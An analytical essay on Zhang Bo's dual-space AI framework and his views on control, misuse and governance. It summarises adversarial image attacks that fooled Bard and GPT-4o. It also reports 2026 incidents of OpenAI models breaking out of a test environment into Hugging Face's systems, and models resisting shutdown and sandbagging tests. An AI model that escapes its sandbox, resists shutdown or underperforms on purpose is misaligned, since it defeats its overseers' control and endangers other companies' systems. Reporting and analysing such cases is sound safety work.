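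Reinforcement learning then improved models without much new human writing. Tang told the summit that users of GLM-4.5, a model from his company Zhipu, had asked it to program a version of *Plants vs. Zombies* and got something full of bugs. His team collected many programming environments in which a computer could check the model's work, and rewarded the model for code that passed. Nobody had to write down how to program a game, but people did have to build the checks, and a defender of Zhang could call those knowledge too.

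Neither Sutton's essay nor Li's article mentions Zhang, so the case against his framework has to rest on general arguments about human knowledge. Both men also partly agree with Zhang. Li thinks scaling may be reaching its limits, and he reports that Sutton sees no route to AGI through language models. Li Wenyao (2025), in *2025外滩大会*, explains Sutton's view that human data is running out and AI will have to learn from its own experience of the world. Sutton and Zhang agree that today's models depend on what people have written and that machines need to act, but Zhang considers this dependence a strength and Sutton considers it a limit that AI should outgrow.

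### Proofs checked in Lean

Mathematics is a good way to test whether AI needs explicit symbols. Lean is a programming language in which people or machines write a proof so precisely that a small program can check every step against fixed rules. Lean works much like symbolic AI, and anyone can rerun the check.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). That month OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the time needed to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the core algorithm to an internal model that worked without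 human input. OpenAI's refutation also came with a Lean proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

In the local smoothing case, a network found an argument that mathematicians had missed for 35 years, and the symbolic program then confirmed it. This counts against the dual-space model, which assigns perception to the network and reasoning to symbols. But it fits a weaker version of Zhang's view, in which people need symbols to trust what a network has found.

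*新一代知识工程* (Wang Meng, Wang Zhongqing, Chen Lu and colleagues, 2025) summarises a similar proposal that Liu Jun of Xi'an Jiaotong University had made at a China Computer Federation meeting in July 2024. Liu judged that large models were poor at complex reasoning and at correcting themselves, and recommended pairing them with symbolic solvers and verifiers. The 2026 proofs have made the judgement about reasoning out of date, but the advice about verifiers still looks sound. It applies only to problems that people can state formally, since no program can check a medical diagnosis or a legal opinion the way Lean checks a proof.

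### What single neurons do

The 2020 paper argued that a network's internal features do not correspond to human concepts. Its evidence was neuron 147, which seemed to detect birds until the researchers attacked the network. Recent work on language models is more encouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in one open model have one main function. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, so a single neuron may have one function for each. Anthropic found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

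Researchers have also found order in how concepts relate to one another. Li Guojie cites *The geometry of concepts* (2024), in which Li, Michaud and colleagues used a second network to break a language model's activity down into many separate features. Some related features formed near-parallelograms, so that the step from "man" to "woman" roughly matched the step from "king" to "queen":

v(woman) − v(man) ≈ v(queen) − v(king)

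Nobody had supplied these relations as rules. The 2020 paper proposed adding a term to the training objective to push a network's features towards human topics, and these findings suggest that ordinary training already does this to some extent.

They do not settle the case of neuron 147, which belonged to an image network under attack. A neuron can have one clear function on ordinary text and still respond to the wrong thing when someone has designed the input to mislead it. Knowing what each neuron does is also not enough to explain an answer, which depends on how large numbers of neurons act together. But the evidence now goes against the 2020 paper on the narrower question of whether networks learn meaningful parts.

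### Consistency and altered pictures

Zhang's complaint that models are fragile has held up better. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly on every try.

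Random errors alone would cause part of such a fall. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will be right five times in a row only 86 percent of the time (0.97⁵), so the lower score does not prove that small changes of wording confuse the models. Kelly and colleagues also deliberately made the questions hard for machines by building them from ones that some model had already got wrong. But a person who relies on a system every day needs it to be right every time, which is what Zhang asks for.

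Vision accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Zhang's group first found adversarial examples so effective in vision, and the old attacks still work in new forms. In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023), Dong, Chen and colleagues, including Zhu Jun and Su Hang, tested whether pictures designed to fool openly available networks would also fool commercial chatbots. The pictures misled Google's Bard 22 percent of the time. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues achieved success rates above 90 percent against OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1.

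The 2025 attack exploits the gap between feature space and semantic space that the 2020 paper described. The attacker takes random crops of a picture and adjusts the pixels until open networks give those crops vectors close to those of a different picture, the target. A person still sees the original, while the chatbot describes something like the target. OpenAI has since replaced all three models, so the figure does not measure today's best systems. It does show that models trained on an enormous amount of human text, and able to reason at length, were still open to the same kind of attack as Inception v3, so if training text counts as knowledge, this kind of knowledge did not make them robust.

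### Influence on other researchers

Zhang has most directly influenced the people who worked with him. Zhu and Su helped to write the 2020 paper, and much of its evidence came from their earlier experiments, so they influenced him too. The attack on Bard continued that line of work. Zhu's best-known later project, the video generator Vidu, took a different approach and uses a transformer trained on video. He is chief scientist of Shengshu, the company that makes it.

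Tang adopted the three-generation scheme. He credited Zhang with it in 2020, and a slide that he dated 2019 and was still using in 2023 divides the history of AI in this way and also refers to DARPA. His laboratory had also built a system close in spirit to the dual-space model. When asked who directed the 2003 film with scenes shot at the Quality Cafe in Los Angeles, the system linked the café to two films, *Old School* and *Gone in 60 Seconds*, and each film to its director, and a person can follow every link. It then used the date to choose Todd Phillips, who directed *Old School*.

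In 2019, however, Tang's laboratory stopped work on knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks of linked items, and moved everyone to large models. ChinaTalk quotes Tang as saying the lab "firmly paused" this research even though it was doing well internationally. A five-year plan in his slides, also begun in 2019, still combines the two approaches. It sets a large pretrained model beside a memory that includes knowledge graphs, and adds parts for reasoning and catching errors.

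Chinese specialists in knowledge engineering, the craft of putting knowledge into a form that machines can use, have reached similar conclusions. At the 2024 federation meeting, Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, described a "knowledge + data" route that joins structured knowledge of a field to a large model. Chen Huajun of Zhejiang University argued that with limited computing power, researchers should look for gains from better ways of representing knowledge as well as from larger models. Zhan Weidong (2026), a linguist at Peking University, suggests that linguists can turn their knowledge of subtle meanings into structured training data. But the report of the meeting does not name Zhang, and it traces the field to its own earlier work on expert systems and knowledge graphs, so the resemblance may come from a shared problem rather than from Zhang's influence.

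The dates and the engineers' own accounts do not support the stronger claim, made in some press coverage, that the framework shaped today's large models. OpenAI released the first GPT model in 2018, before Zhang presented his full framework at the end of that year. Tang says in his slides that his laboratory's ChatGLM followed the development of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Wang and colleagues write that Chinese large models in general followed a path opened by American ones. Zhang's influence is easier to see in the goals that Chinese researchers set for these models. In his ten-year plan, for instance, Tang calls for content that is credible, reliable, safe and explainable, which is almost exactly what Zhang had asked of third-generation AI.

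## His views on control, misuse and governance

Zhang was warning about control before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 10 November 2022 he told an AI ethics forum at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that people used to expect to lose control of machines only when machines approached human intelligence. The English versions of his next remark differ in strength. China Daily (2022) quotes him as saying "it appears as though we've started to lose control sooner than expected". Logogram's newsletter essay on Zhang and two other scientists, *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, gives it as "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary".

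### Two meanings of losing control

Losing control of an AI system can mean being unable to predict its output. A chatbot that invents the words of a school song is out of control in this sense, but its operators can still switch it off. Losing control can also mean that a system works against its operators, for instance by deceiving them, copying itself to another computer or avoiding shutdown.

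Nearly all of Zhang's evidence at Wuzhen concerned unpredictable output. He cited biased and inaccurate information that could lead to disastrous decisions, deepfakes (realistic fabricated pictures and videos), and algorithms so unreliable that a system under attack might act destructively. The adversarial examples from his own laboratory are failures of the same kind. None of this involved a machine resisting people, and a network that mistakes a mountain for a dog gives little reason to expect that a more capable one will refuse to be switched off. Yet China Daily also reports that he wanted measures against losing control of "potentially sentient robots", so he moved between the two meanings of losing control in a single speech.

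Logogram finds the views of all three scientists "somewhat fuzzy" in their details, and the criticism fits Zhang here. Other Chinese writing on AI is also vague about control. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) finds no established definition of "loss of control" in it. Writers generally treat the term as the opposite of control, so anything short of full control counts, including a chatbot's mistakes.

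Better evidence of systems crossing their operators' limits came in 2026. China News Service's *人工智能安全风险凸显* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI admitted two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* notes that the framework covers industry reports of models resisting shutdown and deliberately doing badly on tests. In 2022 little evidence supported Zhang's remark as a warning about machines that resist control, but much more does now.

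### Freedom, alignment and consciousness

Zhang does not think people should aim for complete control. He argues that machines cannot become intelligent if they obey people in everything, and that "we need to give them a certain degree of freedom and initiative". This makes sense because a program that follows only the steps its programmer foresaw can solve only problems the programmer already knows how to solve. Anthropic's model, for example, found a new algorithm for 3-SAT that nobody could have dictated to it.

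Zhang's argument supports letting an intelligent machine choose its methods, but it does not show that the machine must also be free to choose its goals, refuse correction or ignore its operators' limits. A company can let a model try any line of proof and still decide which problem it works on, which computers it can reach and when it stops.

He also doubts the need for full alignment. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. Logogram reports his view that fully aligning a large language model with humans would require giving it self-awareness (自我意识), which he considers unnecessary because machine intelligence need not be the same as human intelligence. This treats alignment as making a machine resemble a person. Alignment researchers mostly want AI systems to serve people's purposes reliably, as a far less capable navigation system can do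 without anything like a human mind. Even if Zhang is right that machines need not think like people, they would still need to do what people intend.

Elsewhere he warns of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness" (主观意识). Taken literally, the phrase refers to inner experience, and it is unclear why that would make a machine more dangerous. Logogram suggests that he means a combination of stable long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan. A system with these traits could foresee an attempt to stop it and act first, whether or not it felt anything. This makes better sense of the warning, but it is Logogram's reading, not Zhang's definition. A 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun of Peking University and six colleagues contains the same ambiguity, recommending the development of human-like consciousness in machines but elsewhere treating consciousness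 as a source of danger.

How well Zhang's views fit together depends on whether self-awareness and subjective consciousness are the same property. If they are, full alignment would require what he fears, so he has a strong reason to avoid full alignment. Otherwise, he needs to explain why one is merely unnecessary and the other catastrophic.

Zhang expects people to lose control of machines that surpass human intelligence and says "such bots should be restricted and regulated". The restrictions would have to come before people lost control, so regulators would need some sign that a system was getting close. In July 2023, according to the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao, Zhang saw "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in ChatGPT because it conversed much as people do and handled many tasks in any field. This describes a trend but doesn't set a threshold for imposing restrictions.

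Yicai's *专访张宏江* (2026) is an interview with Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In 2024 he and other scientists signed a statement in Beijing that set five red lines for AI: copying or improving itself autonomously, seeking power, helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people. He thinks the July escape may have crossed some of them.

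### Remedies for misuse and mistaken use

In 2022 Zhang Bo distinguished deliberate abuse of AI (滥用, *lànyòng*) from mistaken use that causes unintended harm (误用, *wùyòng*). A criminal who clones a voice to ask a victim's family for money is abusing AI, while a hospital that acts on a model's confident but wrong diagnosis is using it mistakenly.

Zhang wants compulsory rules against misuse, backed by "legal constraints and public opinion supervision", meaning scrutiny by the press and the public. He recommends dealing with mistaken use through rigorous evaluation, supervision from research to use, and remedies prepared in advance.

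Evaluation alone would not be enough, because a system that passes many tests can still fail often when it is widely used. If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance that it passes all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 1,000 tests without a failure, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. A million uses a day could still bring up to about 3,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and Zhang warned in 2021 that existing algorithms were "very fragile" when real conditions were very different. Supervision after release can catch some of the failures that tests miss, and prepared remedies can limit the damage.

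By 2023 Zhang was also asking for "thorough evaluations and predictions" as part of the design of autonomous systems. Logogram compares this with two later sets of rules, California's SB 53 and the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI. Both require a developer to publish or file a framework stating which risks it will test for and how the results affect its safeguards. The European code also asks developers to predict when their systems will reach further risk thresholds. Zhang stated the principle early, but he did not say who would do the evaluations or what result should stop a release.

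Zhang Bo's two categories depend on what people intend, so harm that a system causes by its own actions doesn't fit easily into either. Zhang Hongjiang uses three categories: bad actors exploit a system, designers build it with malice, or a system built without malice causes unexpected damage while carrying out a task. The last worries him most, and he puts the July escape there. Zhang Bo could count the escape as mistaken use, since nobody intended it. But evaluation is one of his main remedies for mistaken use, and OpenAI's models escaped during an evaluation, so evaluators also need secure places to test.

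Law has limits against misuse too. Zhang Hongjiang points out that anyone can easily retrain a model whose weights are public, which makes misuse more likely. Courts cannot recall copies of such a model, even when they punish someone who used it for fraud.

Zhang Bo wants countries to cooperate on a "set of standards that aligns with the interests of all humanity". His 2022 speech *Make Responsible AI*, quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), calls for specialists in law and ethics to join the engineers, and for people to settle what "moral" and "ethical" mean. Governments that disagree about ethics could take a long time to agree on a common standard if they must first settle those meanings. They could agree sooner on narrower matters, such as how to test whether a model will help with a cyberattack.

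### RealAI and the question of weapons

Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells technology for protecting AI systems. Logogram notes that this post gives him an incentive to emphasise safety and security. Compulsory evaluation would probably bring companies like RealAI more customers.

Zhang's commercial interest is a reason to check his claims. Dong and colleagues published the method and success rates of their attacks on image networks, so other laboratories can repeat them. Nobody can test the statement that people have "already lost control" in the same way, so the speaker's interest matters more in judging it. But that interest does not explain everything he says. In 2022 Zhang dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to create weapons, and someone who wanted only to sell protection would be unlikely to play down such a frightening threat. He considered deepfake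 fraud the more serious present danger.

That judgement now looks wrong, at least for cyberattacks. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), scientists from several countries met in London in April 2026 and warned that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skill could acquire some of the cyberattack methods of states within a year. The escape three months later supports this forecast, because models that can break out of an isolated environment and into another company's systems could do the same for an attacker. In their statement, the scientists also warned about biological misuse, for which the evidence is still more expert concern than actual attacks.

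At Wuzhen, Zhang had mostly described AI systems as targets of attack, which may have been right for the technology of 2022. But his remedies for misuse are better suited to fraud than to weapons. Police can investigate a fraud afterwards and a court can order compensation, whereas an attack on a power grid or a hospital network may do irreversible harm before anyone knows who is responsible.

### Development first

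On 20 September 2026 a student at Zhang Bo's old secondary school in Fujian asked him how to balance the governance of AI with innovation. He replied that China must put development first. According to Zhang Liqing's Chinese report, Zhang Bo said that if China does not master AI, the world will be hard to govern in the future, and that governing AI will be possible only if "we" master it. "We" (我们) could mean people in general, but the sentence before it is about China.

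Five years earlier, in June 2021, Zhang had called innovative development and safety governance "equally important" and said that the industry could not develop healthily with safety problems, according to *AI needs to be safe and controllable, experts say* (Cheng, 2021). That is close to the official position. Xinhua's July 2026 commentary on a speech by President Xi Jinping, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之二* (2026), calls for giving development and security equal weight. Zhang's 2026 answer leans further towards development than the official wording does, but a spoken reply at a school event is weak evidence that he changed his mind, and at Wuzhen he had already wanted the industry to have "liberty and autonomy" to develop in the right direction.

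A serious argument supports the answer. Evaluators who have never built a large model will struggle to find its faults, and a country that only rents AI from foreign companies cannot inspect the weights or insist on changes. Other senior Chinese scientists hold similar views. In Caixin's *对话龚克* (2026), the scientist and educator Gong Ke argues that people cannot demand absolute safety and stop making progress, and that failing to develop is the greatest danger. He wants flexible regulation, with ethical rules built into engineering.

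Chinese scientists have also argued for slowing down. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huang both signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on models more powerful than GPT-4. Zeng told Shen (2023) that generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, while companies were rushing to build models and few people were discussing how to prevent harm. He thought six months was too short to solve the problem but much better than no preparation. Huang later said that one should build stronger shields and not blunt the spear, and preferred to speed up work on defences.

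Zhang Hongjiang's argument bears more directly on Zhang Bo's. He accepts that if one country stops, another will catch up, and concludes that countries need a joint supervision system because none can rely on the others' restraint. He thinks national interests should give way where human survival is at risk. He also wants more money and effort spent on testing models and less on extending their abilities. He concedes that a joint system would be harder to run than nuclear arms control. Nuclear tests leave physical traces that satellites and seismic stations can detect, whereas AI models are software, and many competing companies build them.

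Mastering AI does not by itself ensure control over it, as the July escape at OpenAI, one of the leading companies, showed. China's own mastery also would not protect it from systems built elsewhere. Xiao argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that no country can manage the most serious risks alone, because trouble from cyber operations, biological research or autonomous weapons spreads across borders. Every country can also use Zhang's reasoning, and if the United States and China each insist on mastering AI before they govern it, both have a reason to keep racing.

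Zhang says that people have lost control of simple systems, that even the developers of large models cannot explain them, and that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. If he is right on all three points, there is further good reason to delay more capable models until researchers understand the present ones.

Zhang avoids the contradiction if by "development" he means developing third-generation AI. Building AI that people can explain and control would then be safety work, and putting it first would fit what he has said since 2020. But when the student asked, he spoke of China mastering AI in general, not only explainable systems. If he also means the rapid growth of today's large models, his view of governance conflicts with his view of control.

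### The meaning of anquan

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. A call for AI anquan may mean preventing accidental failures, keeping hackers out, or protecting the state from AI. Official documents often combine these aims. TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI, which Wasil and Durgin quote, include warnings about models that can deceive people or copy themselves. They also list content that incites the subversion of state power, and instruct providers to suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day.

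Foreign readers can therefore wrongly assume that "safety" in a Chinese document refers to the same concerns as their own. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites an AI anquan pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other companies signed in December 2024, and advises caution about the belief that Chinese and Western views are converging. People's Daily's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) treats AI mainly as a matter of national security. But anquan increasingly covers risks that Western researchers would recognise. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that version 2.0 of the TC260 framework shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's constant attention to the content of information.

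Zhang's examples mostly concern unreliable systems, attacks and fraud. He says little about political content when he discusses safety, so an English reader can usually take him to mean the safety and technical security of AI systems.

### Influence on policy

Zhang has held at least one official advisory post. According to Logogram, he was an expert on intelligent robots for the 863 programme, a state plan for advanced technology. The government therefore sought his advice on research, but the post is not evidence that it consulted him on regulation. Other people lead the bodies that now speak for China on AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, as the country's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. MIRI names Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao among the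 association's leaders, and does not mention Zhang in its collection of Chinese statements on AI governance.

Researchers such as Wasil and Durgin cite Zhang as a representative of Chinese opinion, which shows that he is prominent. Showing that he influenced policy would require a drafting record, a citation in a policy document or an official's account that credits him. The available evidence is weaker and consists of similarities between his language and that of policy.

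The closest match is in the first version of the TC260 framework, from 2024. Its list of risks, as summarised in Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework*, includes poor interpretability, weak robustness and adversarial attacks. Zhang and his colleagues described the same faults in 2020, but these are standard terms in machine learning, and the drafters could have taken them from hundreds of other papers.

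In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for remedies similar to Zhang's, namely laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response and keeping AI under human control. But the official phrase pairs abuse with malicious use (滥用恶用), both of which are deliberate. Zhang's distinctive contribution was to pair abuse with unintended harm (滥用误用), and the official phrase omits unintended harm.

In January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, used "developing responsible AI" as a subtitle in *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书*. The phrase is similar to the title of Zhang's 2022 speech at Wuzhen, but the institute traces its work to its own earlier reports, beginning with a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI. Some of the shared language is older. Fu notes in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* that the State Council's 2017 plan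 for AI already emphasised safe and controlled progress.

There is no evidence that Zhang Bo helped to found the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West, or signed their statements. His name is also easy to attach to the series by mistake, because two other Zhangs have been prominent in it. Zhang Yaqin founded it in October 2023 with Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and it has met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Wasil and Durgin list Zhang Yaqin and Zhang Hongjiang among the main signatories of its joint statement. Neither they nor Tsinghua AIR name Zhang Bo, but both mention only leading participants, so he could have attended a session.
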